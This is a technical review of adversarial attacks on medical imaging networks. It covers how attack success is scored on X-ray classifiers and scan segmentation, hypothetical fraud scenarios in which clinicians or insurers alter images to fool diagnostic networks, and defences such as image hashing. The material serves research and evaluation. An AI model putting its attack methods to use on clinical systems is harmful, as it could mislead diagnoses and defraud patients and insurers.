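For the wrist X-ray network in the earlier example, with c = 0.90 and r = 0.62, the difference is about 7 points (38% against 31%). For a network that guesses, under an attack that does nothing, c and r are both one in nine, and the difference is the entire 89%. A published rate of 89% that counts every wrong answer could therefore come from this case or from a highly effective attack on a good network, such as one with 90% clean accuracy and 11% robust accuracy, where the corrected success rate is 88%.

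Counting every wrong answer also makes the rate redundant, because for single-label images it equals 100% minus the accuracy under attack. Curl's team reports that accuracy as a separate, complementary measure.

The corrected rate should still be reported with clean accuracy, because a network that guesses gets its few correct answers by luck, and any disturbance that makes it guess again will turn most of them wrong. The corrected rate also scores networks with different clean accuracies on different images, so robust accuracy over the whole test set is a fairer way to rank them. A transfer test should count only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the substitute did too.

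The team's recommendation to report several measures is still reasonable, because two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how visible they are, and a radiologist might notice one of them. This argument holds without the correlations, which do not support it if most of the successes were misreadings that existed before the attack.

### Three more figures to recheck

The ensemble attack appeared to transfer with little loss, succeeding 92.3% of the time against 93.4% in the white-box setting. Curl's team took this as evidence that combining gradients makes attacks carry over. But the attack combined the gradients of all the networks in a family, apparently including the target's, which the attacker cannot access under the threat model. The 1.1-point gap can arise from averaging alone. If the altered images are the same whichever network is named as the substitute, each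 target has the same score in both settings, but transformers make up three of the seven white-box pairs and only six of the 18 transfer pairs. For example, scores of 100% for transformers and 88.5% for convolutional networks would produce both published averages. A proper test would leave the target out of the ensemble.

On CheXpert, transfer attacks fooled convolutional networks on 52.8% of images and white-box attacks on 79.6%, while transformers were fooled every time. The team attributes the convolutional networks' lower rates to the 14 simultaneous labels, and a version of *Beyond Attack Success Rate* on a second preprint server suggests that convolutional systems for such tasks may have some inherent robustness to transfer attacks. Neither version gives the rule for when a prediction with 14 labels counts as wrong. Ma and colleagues needed a budget of only 1/255 to defeat undefended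 medical networks almost completely. A white-box attack that fails on a fifth of the images therefore more likely points to a problem in the scoring or the attack than to robustness, which makes this result a poor basis for choosing a hospital's network.

The team also wrongly describes RetinaMNIST as greyscale cross-sectional scans of the retina. Those scans belong to a different MedMNIST set with four classes, while RetinaMNIST holds colour photographs with five grades. Judging by the class count, the team seems to have used the right images, but only the code can confirm it.

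### What outsiders can do with the released files

Bortsova and colleagues released their code and all their trained models, which few medical imaging groups do. All three image collections are public, and the X-rays and tissue patches have official test sets. An outsider can use the models to rerun the attacks on the same targets and look for the cause of the DenseNet-121 exception. More usefully, they can replace FGSM and PGD with stronger transfer attacks, or add a white-box attack, and measure how much of the remaining AUC survives. Repeating the training several times with the released code would show how much of each difference is due to chance. An outsider can't use these files to determine whether private data protects a real product, because both halves of each collection came from the same source, and a real attacker's images would probably differ more from the product's training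 data.

The files for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* are on the Open Science Framework. The most valuable check is to run the unaltered test images through each network exactly as the code does and count the correct answers, which takes minutes on PathMNIST. A clean accuracy near 11% would mean that the tissue results mostly measure guessing. If it were near 90%, the networks would have had medical training after all, and the flat curve would need another explanation.

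Since ImageNet parameters are public, an outsider could try this without the team's files, but would get the same result only by knowing how the team turned 1,000 outputs into nine and, if it used a random final layer, the random seed. If the saved files include each network's prediction for every image before and after the attack, the corrected success rate can be calculated without running new attacks. But if the networks really had no medical training, recalculating the rate would not make these results evidence about diagnosis. That would require training the seven networks on the four collections, publishing their clean accuracy, and generating the 980 sets of altered images again.

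## Chest X-rays and the question of which errors do harm

A chest X-ray can show fluid around a lung, an enlarged heart and a tumour at once, so networks that read these images usually give a separate answer for each finding. Curl's team did not say when such a set of answers counts as wrong, and researchers have no agreed rule. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) argue that the field's tests, borrowed from work on everyday photographs where one object fills the picture, give misleading results on X-rays.

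Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Nine reduced the task to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Every paper used a single image collection, nine tested a single network design, and eleven considered only an attacker with full access to the model. Seven tested a defence, but Ghamizi and colleagues rate only two of those defences as strong. Most papers ran potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, with few steps and small budgets.

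They also claim that yes-or-no tests make networks look too robust, because a network with many outputs is easier to attack. Yet their own results with 18 outputs led them to argue that earlier reports made networks look too vulnerable, and that the reported 100% attack success is "far from true". Either claim can be right, depending on what counts as a successful attack.

### One X-ray with two findings

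Suppose a network has three outputs: pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, which can need emergency treatment), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and "no finding". An X-ray shows both diseases, and the network correctly answers yes, yes, no. An attack can flip any combination of the three outputs, which allows 2³ − 1 = 7 wrong answers. The table shows invented results for 1,000 such X-rays, all of which the network read correctly before the attack.

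| Pneumothorax | Effusion | No finding | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 100 (still correct) |
| Yes | No | No | 300 |
| No | Yes | No | 120 |
| No | No | Yes | 80 |
| No | No | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 90 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50 |

The last four answers are contradictory because they either combine "no finding" with a disease or report neither. Simple software could reject them, so the success rate depends on the rule for handling them.

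| What counts as a success | X-rays | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any output flips | 900 | 90% |
| The answer is wrong but coherent | 500 | 50% |
| The network misses the pneumothorax | 310 | 31% |
| It misses the pneumothorax and the answer is coherent | 200 | 20% |
| It misses both diseases | 140 | 14% |

The rule also determines what the attack should aim for, so researchers have to choose it before they build the attack. An attack that raises the total error flips whichever outputs are easiest to change, so 31% understates what an attack aimed at the pneumothorax could achieve. Averaging the AUC over all findings, as Dong and colleagues did for ChestX-ray14, avoids choosing a rule but doesn't show which disease the network missed.

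### Labels that experts dispute

Radiologists also make errors, and Ghamizi and colleagues cite a count in which they misread 32% of abnormal chest X-rays. Labels in public collections add further errors, because software extracted those of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert from written reports. Physicians labelled only 27% of a third collection, PadChest, by hand.

CheXpert labels doubtful findings "uncertain", and researchers usually convert these labels to a yes or a no. In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) counted uncertain cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and oedema (fluid in the lung) as present, and uncertain cases of their other four labels as absent. Suppose a laboratory scored test images this way, and an attack lowered the predicted probability of oedema in an uncertain case from 0.55 to 0.45. The attack would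 count as a success, but if the laboratory had counted uncertain cases as absent, the same attack would have corrected the network's error.

To allow for several findings and for doubt, Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap P_k|}{k}$$

Here T is the set of the k most probable findings according to the label, and P is the set of the k findings the network ranks highest after the attack. If the true findings are pneumothorax and effusion, and the attacked network ranks effusion first and an enlarged heart second, the score at k = 2 is one out of two, or 50%.

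The score becomes arbitrary when the number of true findings is not k. If an X-ray has two true findings, both labelled 1, the definition does not specify which is "most probable" at k = 1. At k = 3, an arbitrary absent finding takes the third place in T. A healthy X-ray has no true findings, so all its labels tie. Another laboratory would need the tie-breaking code to get the same numbers.

### Seven networks without a clean score

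Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven networks with 18 outputs each. Six were DenseNet-121s trained on different collections, one of which was a mixture of ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. The seventh, a ResNet-50, was trained on the same mixture. The table gives the scores of the six DenseNets, in percent, on 5,120 ChestX-ray14 images under 25-step PGD at 1/255. "Own" means the attack was built on the target itself, and "transferred" gives the range over attacks built on the other five. Ranking the 18 outputs at random would score 5.6% at k = 1 and 16.7% at k = 3.

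| Training collection | k = 1, own | k = 1, transferred | k = 3, own | k = 3, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8 | 15.7–15.8 | 21.4 | 21.6–21.8 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 | 6.3 | 6.1–6.4 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 9.0–10.0 | 34.9 | 34.9–35.4 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 8.0–8.5 | 27.9 | 27.0–27.5 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 7.1–7.3 | 21.2 | 26.1–27.6 |
| Mixture | 4.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 32.1 | 36.1–36.8 |

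Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that robustness varies widely between networks, with the ChestX-ray14 network ten times as robust as the CheXpert one. They also show that the ChestX-ray14 network is best at k = 1, but the PadChest network is best at k = 3.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the table, because the corresponding scores on unaltered images are missing. Ghamizi and colleagues say only that every network had an average AUC above 0.79. Each network's score hardly depends on which other network produced the attack, and in several rows an attacker who had the target's parameters did no more damage than one who didn't. The simplest explanation is that the transferred images barely changed the networks' answers, so the scores are close to what the networks would get without an attack. The tenfold gap would then mostly reflect how well each network reads ChestX-ray14 images,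 and one of them had trained on that collection.

The attack also looks weak, because the score at k = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few. PGD may also have optimized the wrong objective, since it raises the error over all 18 outputs, which need not change the one that ranks first. Rao and colleagues similarly found that their attacks on CheXpert became less effective with too many steps or too large a budget.

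The evidence against relying on one collection is stronger. The ChestX-ray14 network scored 13.8% at k = 1 on images from its own collection, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. Among the networks trained on the mixture, DenseNet-121 outperformed ResNet-50 at k = 3 on ChestX-ray14 images (32.1% to 22.3%) but did worse on CheXpert images (19.1% to 30.9%). The ranking from one collection did not carry over to another, whether these gaps come from the attack or from ordinary accuracy. The six DenseNets come from a public library, TorchXRayVision, so others could compute the missing clean scores without retraining.

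### Rare combinations as a measure of risk

Ghamizi and colleagues separate misses, in which the correct disease is not among the network's top answers, from misinterpretations, in which the top answer is the wrong disease. A misinterpretation matters less, they argue, if the two diseases need similar treatment, belong to the same family or often occur together. They turned only the last of these into a number. They counted how often each pair of findings appears together in ChestX-ray14 and inverted the counts, so that rare pairs get high values. Infiltration often appears with atelectasis, for example, but seldom with pneumothorax. They then attacked each network to push it towards findings that rarely accompany its original top answer, and scored the result as

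$$\mathrm{RISK} = \sum_i p_i(x') \, C_{i,y^*}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to finding i on the altered image x′, y* is its original top answer and C is the table of inverted counts.

This attack reduced the ChestX-ray14 network's score at k = 1 from 13.8% to 2.7%, and the mixture network's score at k = 3 from 32.1% to 11.1%. The untargeted attack had therefore missed many errors. On the new measure, the ChestX-ray14 network was the safest, at 0.17 to 0.18, and the PadChest network was the riskiest, at 0.27 to 0.28.

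But rarity is a poor measure of harm. If a network answers "no finding" for a patient with a collapsed lung, it makes the most dangerous error in the example above without producing a rare pair. A fraudster would also avoid strange combinations, which attract scrutiny. And because the formula multiplies probabilities, a network that gives low probabilities to everything gets a low RISK score whichever finding it ranks first. A better measure would need clinicians to judge how much harm each error does.

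Ghamizi and colleagues recommend that researchers state a precise and realistic threat model, explain how the attacker's substitute relates to the target's training data, choose a metric that fits the task, and identify the consequences of each error. They also recommend testing defended networks against strong attacks, which their own experiments did not do. They used PGD, although they call AutoAttack current good practice, and they tested no adversarially trained network.

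### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

A realistic threat model needs an attacker with a motive. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) find that motive in how the United States pays for healthcare. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite puts fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors already "upcode", choosing the billing code that pays most. Insurers demand test results as proof, and the researchers expect them to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation too. Finlayson and colleagues describe four hypothetical attackers.

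| Attacker | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Alters images of borderline moles so that the insurer's network approves surgery | Fees for unnecessary operations |
| Company running a cancer drug trial | Alters chest scans so that a network measures smaller tumours | A positive trial result |
| Insurer | Alters mildly positive eye images so that a network calls them healthy | Fewer operations to pay for |
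| Eye doctor | Sticks a patterned patch on the camera lens so that every eye looks diseased | More procedures |

The dermatologist needs false alarms and the insurer needs misses, so a success rate that counts any changed prediction doesn't measure either threat. A cheat could also submit a diseased image from another patient, but X-rays and retinal photographs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so software could notice the swap. An adversarial example would avoid that check because it uses the patient's own image.

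To show that such attacks were feasible, they trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumothorax. PGD attacks that used the network's parameters reduced its accuracy from 94.9% to 0%, and attack images made with a separately trained ResNet-50 reduced it to 15.1%. A visible patch, also made without the target's parameters, reduced it to 9.7%. As a control, they pasted in patches cut from ordinary X-rays. Accuracy was still 92.1%, but the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54. Accuracy alone did not show this damage, just as it had not shown the weakness of Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray network. The code is on GitHub.

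Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues took the argument to policymakers in *Science* with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), and suggested that regulators assess resilience to such attacks when they review medical devices. Later papers give the same motives for attacks. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* lists insurance fraud and favourable trial results, and *Jekyll* (2021), on attacks with image generators, also expects that insurers may use algorithms to verify diagnoses before paying.

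### Whether a hospital would face such an attack

Attackers may have a real motive and still be unlikely to use adversarial examples. To alter an X-ray, an attacker has to reach the file between the scanner and the neural network. Someone with that access could often change the report or submit a false bill instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, which did not involve adversarial examples. Where a radiologist also reads the image, a wrong answer from the network may have no effect. Ghamizi and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to assume that an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data.

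The public record partly supports the sceptic. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), whose researchers worked on the *Science* article, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) still described malicious use as theoretically possible. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence, though, because a successful attack leaves a normal-looking image and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet.

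A cheaper protection may be to have scanners store a hash of every image, as Finlayson and colleagues propose. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a pixel. An insurer could recompute the hash and reject altered files, even if its neural network is easy to fool. This would not stop a patch on the lens, which changes the image before the scanner records it. Hospitals are also slow to update their systems. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the change to a newer set of diagnostic codes may have taken up to 15 years.

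Robustness tests can still be useful in a hospital that no one attacks. If a change that no clinician would notice reverses a network's diagnosis, the network probably relies on something other than the disease, and the same weakness might show up with a new scanner. Pal and colleagues make this argument and recommend using attacks to stress-test a system before it goes into use. The argument works best if the altered images could plausibly occur. PGD's calculated patterns almost never do, so they tried to produce more natural changes.

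### X-rays rebuilt by an image generator

Their attack uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The generator compresses an X-ray into a smaller numerical form, adds noise, and then removes the noise while following the prompt "chest X-ray image of *t* pathology", where *t* is a made-up word rather than the name of a disease. The attack leaves the generator and the diagnostic network unchanged. It adjusts only the part that converts the prompt into numbers, until the network misdiagnoses the rebuilt X-ray. These adjustments rely on the network's gradients, so the attacker needs full access to it.

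With 15 labels, Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network marks every true finding absent, regardless of its output for the other labels. This is the strictest rule in the example above, where it gave 14%. With a single disease, they count any output that disagrees with the true label, including on images the network misclassified before the attack. They report AUC but no success rate. They say they kept successful images for the later evaluation, but the single-disease AUC cannot come from those alone. Every diseased X-ray would then score below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, so the AUC would be 0. The published values are 0.39 to 0.56, so failed attempts were probably included.

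In most of Pal and colleagues' comparisons, the attack lowered the AUC more than FGSM, PGD and CW did, but those three may have been badly tuned. On a ResNet that detects atelectasis, PGD lowered the AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, while single-step FGSM lowered it to 0.733. Finlayson and colleagues lowered the AUC of a ResNet-50 to 0.000 with PGD. Pal and colleagues give no perturbation budget or number of steps for the three attacks they compared against.

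Pal and colleagues judged realism in two ways. The first used three automatic measures: SSIM, LPIPS (which compares images through the features of a neural network) and FID (which compares whole collections of images). On all three, the rebuilt X-rays were closer to the originals than the images from the other attacks were, with an SSIM of 0.91 against 0.85 for CW. They acknowledge that these measures cannot show whether the signs of disease survived.

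The second was a clinician's reading, which stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The paper refers to "the clinician" in the singular and does not say whether that person was a radiologist or how many images they read. The percentages could come from as few as 49 and 42 images, in which case the true rates could be as low as about 86% and 58%. Pal and colleagues call the reading an initial assessment and say that several radiologists should repeat it.

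The 73.8% matters more for the attack's validity. For about a quarter of the multi-disease images, the clinician gave a different diagnosis after the attack altered the image, so the network may have been right to change its answer. Some of those different diagnoses could also be ordinary inconsistency, since a clinician who reads the same X-ray twice may reach different conclusions.

Two controls would separate these causes. Radiologists could read the original images twice, without knowing which were repeats, to measure their inconsistency. The generator could also rebuild each X-ray with an ordinary prompt, which would show how much of the lost AUC comes from the rebuilding alone. Because the attack has no pixel budget, another laboratory would need the exact generator, noise level and random seeds to repeat it.

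## Segmentation of scans

Segmentation outlines an organ or a tumour by deciding, for each pixel, whether it belongs to the structure. Doctors use the outlines to measure tumours and aim radiotherapy. It is already hard to say when an attack on a chest X-ray network with 18 outputs has succeeded, and a segmentation network has an output for every pixel. An attack may trim the edge of an outline, shift it, add a false patch elsewhere or erase it.

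### Scoring an outline

Most researchers score outlines with the Dice coefficient, as Paschali and colleagues did for brain scans, or with the closely related intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of pixels that the network marks and B the set that the expert marked, then

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a tumour covers 400 pixels of a 256 × 256 slice. The network marks 500 pixels, and 360 of them lie inside the tumour. Dice is 720/900, or 0.80, and IoU is 360/540, or 0.67. After an attack, the network marks 300 pixels, of which 100 lie inside the tumour, so Dice falls to 200/700, or 0.29.

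Pixel accuracy, the measure closest to ordinary classification accuracy, barely changes under the attack. The network mislabeled 180 of the slice's 65,536 pixels before the attack and 500 after it, so accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.2%. A network that marked nothing would score 99.4%. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, found the same pattern on real scans. Their attack lowered the average Dice on 31 thyroid nodules from 0.76 to 0.47, while pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

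If an attack shifts the outline of a square 10 pixels wide by one pixel, Dice falls to 0.90, but the same shift in a square 100 pixels wide lowers it only to 0.99. Small tumours therefore look more vulnerable than large organs. Some researchers also report the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two outlines lie. If a slice contains no tumour and the network marks none, the Dice formula gives 0/0, so a laboratory has to choose whether to count the slice as perfect or leave it out.

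### When an attack on an outline has succeeded

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted label changes, but a segmentation can worsen gradually, so counting successful attacks requires a threshold. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez, 2021), which adapts AutoAttack to three-dimensional scans, counts an attack as successful when a scan's Dice score falls below half of the network's average on unaltered scans for the same task. If that average is 0.90, an attack that lowers a scan's score from 0.95 to 0.50 fails, while a scan that scored 0.44 before any attack already counts as fooled. The threshold is arbitrary but explicit, and the paper also reports the Dice scores.

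One study used the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public set of 2,633 CT and MRI volumes divided into ten tasks, training networks on 80% of the data and attacking them on the rest. Across the ten tasks and a range of attack budgets, a network with ordinary training had a mean Dice of 0.48 under PGD but only 0.30 under AutoPGD, the version in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. Earlier studies of medical segmentation had relied on PGD, so they probably overstated robustness.

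The other parts of AutoAttack worked less well on segmentation. FAB, which approximates the boundary between two labels with a flat surface, found no adversarial examples, and Daza and colleagues suspect that this approximation does not suit segmentation. Square Attack found some but needed a lot of computation, because a volume has far more places to change than a two-dimensional image. AutoPGD also ran for only 5 steps in the main tests, compared with 100 in the standard version for photographs, so the 0.30 may still be too high.

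The paper's own network, ROG, was trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255. In one example with a liver tumour, ROG's outlines stayed nearly intact under attack, while nnU-Net, the network that won the Decathlon, missed the tumour completely. nnU-Net had only ordinary training, so this comparison is weak evidence about which design is better. On unaltered scans, ROG had a lower average Dice than nnU-Net, 0.69 against 0.75. The code is public.

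### Six networks and four collections

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) added transfer attacks between volumetric segmentation networks, which they say nobody had studied. They describe earlier work as limited to white-box attacks, although Daza and colleagues had used Square Attack, a black-box query attack.

They trained six networks from scratch on each of four public datasets. UNet and SegResNet are convolutional, UNETR and SwinUNETR use transformers, and the two UMamba networks use Mamba, a newer design that handles long sequences with little computation. BTCV has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs, ACDC has 150 heart MRI scans, Hecktor has 524 scans of head and neck cancers, and AbdomenCT-1k has 1,112 abdominal CT scans.

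Three of the four attacks, FGSM, 20-step PGD and CosPGD (a version of PGD for segmentation), had a budget of 8/255. The fourth, VAFA, comes from *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023). VAFA cuts the scan into blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and discards some of that information. A setting called q_max limits how much it discards, so the 8/255 budget does not apply.

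The table shows Dice in percent before an attack and under whichever white-box attack did the most damage.

| Network | BTCV | ACDC | Hecktor | AbdomenCT-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 75.7 → 19.5 | 85.5 → 21.4 | 73.9 → 34.1 | 76.8 → 20.9 |
| SegResNet | 80.8 → 19.7 | 89.7 → 20.4 | 74.7 → 33.0 | 80.9 → 17.4 |
| UNETR | 72.5 → 26.7 | 76.4 → 22.3 | 72.4 → 34.9 | 71.4 → 22.3 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.1 → 24.3 | 84.2 → 21.7 | 71.6 → 34.1 | 79.3 → 25.4 |
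| UMamba-B | 78.4 → 16.7 | 88.2 → 25.0 | 73.5 → 34.3 | 81.1 → 15.0 |
| UMamba-E | 77.1 → 16.5 | 80.9 → 24.4 | 72.2 → 34.3 | 78.1 → 13.9 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that transformers are the most robust and Mamba networks the most vulnerable. They rank the networks by an "attack success rate" that is actually the average number of Dice points lost across all four attacks, including the weak FGSM. UNETR loses the fewest points, 34.2, and SegResNet, a convolutional network, loses the most, 47.0, so the claim about Mamba does not hold for white-box attacks.

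Measuring robustness by Dice points lost also favours a network that starts with a low score. UNETR had the lowest clean Dice on three of the four collections. On the heart scans, it lost 54 points under PGD and UMamba-B lost 63, yet UMamba-B still ended with the higher Dice. The transformers' advantage appears only on abdominal CT. Under PGD on BTCV, the two transformers kept 48.0% and 54.1%, while no other network kept more than 32.1%. Most of this advantage disappears under VAFA.

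The Hecktor column has a different oddity, because six quite different networks all end between 33.0% and 34.9%. The experts outlined two kinds of tumour in these scans. If the average also includes the background as a third class, a network that missed every tumour would score close to

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 33\%$$

A reader might take 34% to mean that the outline was damaged but still partly useful, when the attack had erased nearly everything. The released code would show whether the score includes the background.

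### Which attacks carried over

In the transfer tests, every substitute had trained on the same collection as its target, which usually helped the attacker in the tests by Bortsova and colleagues. The pixel attacks still barely transferred. On BTCV, PGD images made with UNet lowered the other five networks' scores by 1.3 points on average, not much more than the 0.7 points from random noise. FGSM lowered them by 3.4 points and VAFA by 43.4. VAFA was weaker than FGSM only on Hecktor, where it lowered scores by 8.4 points and FGSM lowered them by 12.7.

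VAFA may transfer so well to other networks partly because it degrades the image for any network. Malik and colleagues traced the damage to its changes in the image's low-frequency components, which is consistent with this explanation. Discarding the same amount of information at random would test it. Bortsova and colleagues used a similar control when they scattered their pixel changes.

The q_max setting also needs checking. The article states that Dice falls as q_max rises on all four collections. When q_max rose from 20 to 30, UNet's Dice fell from 56.1% to 19.5% on BTCV, but it barely changed on AbdomenCT-1k (21.0% to 20.9%) or ACDC (49.7% to 49.9%). Either the attack had already reached its full effect at 20 on those two collections, or some results are mislabeled.

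Malik and colleagues also tested the transferred images on SAM-Med3D, a model trained on many datasets. On VAFA images made with UNet from BTCV scans, it had a Dice of 66.3%, while the five other target networks fell to between 19.4% and 45.5%. The researchers credit its large-scale training. But SAM-Med3D also receives a prompt, such as a click inside the organ, that partly reveals the organ's location, and none of the substitute models used to make the images resembled it. The study did not include a white-box attack on SAM-Med3D, so its resistance to an attacker with full access to the model is unknown.

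The group released its code and trained networks, so outsiders can run all these checks without retraining.

### The attack's loss function

PGD attacks a model by increasing a loss, and in segmentation the attacker can choose from several. Cross-entropy adds up an error for every pixel, and the error of a misclassified pixel keeps growing as the network becomes more certain of the wrong class, so PGD keeps working on pixels it has already flipped. A Dice loss directly targets the overlap between the predicted and reference masks.

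Dong and colleagues, whose classification benchmark compared kinds of adversarial training, also attacked a U-Net that segments skin lesions in ISIC photographs and lungs in X-rays of COVID-19 patients. The table lists the U-Net's Dice score under PGD at 8/255. For the transfer attack, they generated the adversarial images on SegNet, another segmentation network.

| Attack loss | Skin, ordinary training | Skin, transfer attack | Skin, adversarial training | Lungs, ordinary training | Lungs, transfer attack | Lungs, adversarial training |
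|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.255 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.856 | 0.887 |
| Dice | 0.140 | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.246 | 0.931 | 0.860 |

On the skin images, at the same attack budget, the network without adversarial training keeps a Dice of 0.255 when the attacker uses cross-entropy and 0.140 when the attacker uses the Dice loss. The choice of loss matters little after adversarial training, so the defence appears to add 0.445 against the cross-entropy attack and 0.554 against the Dice-loss attack.

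The order reverses for transfer attacks, where cross-entropy does more harm on both sets of images. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) also reports greater success with cross-entropy, for FGSM on MRI scans. No loss is always the strongest, so a careful test would run several.

Dong and colleagues also tried an IoU loss, but those results contain an error that readers can find without code. For any single outline, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). It follows that the average Dice over a set of images cannot exceed the value the formula gives for the average IoU. On the skin images at 8/255, the IoU loss left an average IoU of 0.073, which allows an average Dice of at most 0.136, but the published Dice is 0.193. For the U-Net with ordinary training, six of the eight results with the IoU loss exceed this limit, and none of the 16 with the other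 two losses do. The Dice and IoU figures in those six cases cannot describe the same outlines averaged in the same way.

### Ultrasound and typed instructions

The thyroid attack by Dietrich and McShannon needs no gradient. It sends each image to a U-Net up to 500 times, with different speckle noise near the edge of the predicted outline each time, and looks for the version with the lowest Dice score. Computing the score requires the expert's outline, which an outsider would rarely have. The attack changes some pixels by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 69 brightness steps out of 255. This is more than eight times the maximum change that Malik and colleagues allowed, although the similarity index stays at 0.94.

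They then tried three defences that process the image before or during the prediction. The best, a blur followed by a filter, raised Dice under this attack from 0.47 to 0.57 and lowered it by only 0.003 on unaltered images. None of the three helped significantly against a second attack, which altered wave patterns. Dietrich and McShannon built the attack images against the undefended network only and call this a standard protocol. An attacker who knew about the blur could search for noise that still works after blurring, much as Yao and colleagues later evaded detectors.

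Newer segmentation models let the user type what to outline. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted one of them, CLIPSeg, to three kinds of medical image. They attacked the image, left the text unchanged, and published their code. The table shows Dice in percent under FGSM and 40-step PGD.

| ε | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD | Bowel polyps, FGSM | Bowel polyps, PGD | Heart ultrasound, FGSM | Heart ultrasound, PGD |
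|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 0.01 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 75.1 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 46.6 |
| 0.03 | 80.2 | 90.4 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 34.2 |
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 71.1 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 37.7 | 48.2 | 14.5 |

On the skin images, the one-step attack does more damage than the 40-step attack at every budget, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. On both the skin and the polyp images, PGD does less damage at an ε of 0.03 than at 0.01, another sign of a weak attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. No network could outline a lesion from that, so a Dice of 82.7% at that budget would mean that the attack's search failed.

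Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that the ultrasound images are more vulnerable because they have one channel, whereas a colour image keeps information in its other two channels when an attack changes one. But FGSM and PGD change all the channels at once. A more likely explanation is that PGD worked on the ultrasound images and malfunctioned on the skin images.

Typed instructions to a segmentation model can also contain errors, which a pixel budget does not cover. Three studies test accidental errors in prompts or images rather than deliberate attacks. *MedCRP-CL* (2026) includes a test of prompts with typing errors, dropped words and abbreviations, such as "2CV" for a two-chamber view of the heart. Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026), in *On The Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models*, distort the visual prompts that mark an organ's rough position in a 3D scan.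 *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applies 40 kinds of realistic disturbance to images and tests several models, including two for segmentation. It found that the method used to adapt a model to medical images mattered most, and that LoRA, a popular shortcut, lost nearly twice as much performance as full retraining.

### What 8/255 means on a scanner

A CT scanner records density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. Before a network sees the scan, software usually cuts the values off at both ends of a chosen range, the window, and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. A budget ε on the rescaled image then corresponds to

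$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{HU}} = \varepsilon \times W$$

where W is the width of the window in Hounsfield units. For a window of 400 units, a common choice for the abdomen, 8/255 is about 12.5 units. For a window of 1,500 units, often used for lungs, it is about 47. If the software skips the window and rescales the full range of a typical scanner file, about 4,096 units, it is about 129.

Whether an attack is fair depends on the window. An attacker who brightens a tumour by ε and darkens the tissue around it by ε can remove a difference of up to 2ε between them, which is 25 units with the narrow window and 94 with the wide one. Many liver tumours differ from the surrounding liver by less than 94 units, so with the wide window the attack could erase the tumour, as with the hairline fracture described earlier.

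MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so converting a perturbation limit such as 8/255 to the scan's original intensities depends on the scan. If the tissue ranges from 0 to 500 and the software scales by the brightest value, 8/255 is about 16. A single bright artefact at 2,000 raises that to about 63, a much larger share of the contrast between tissues.

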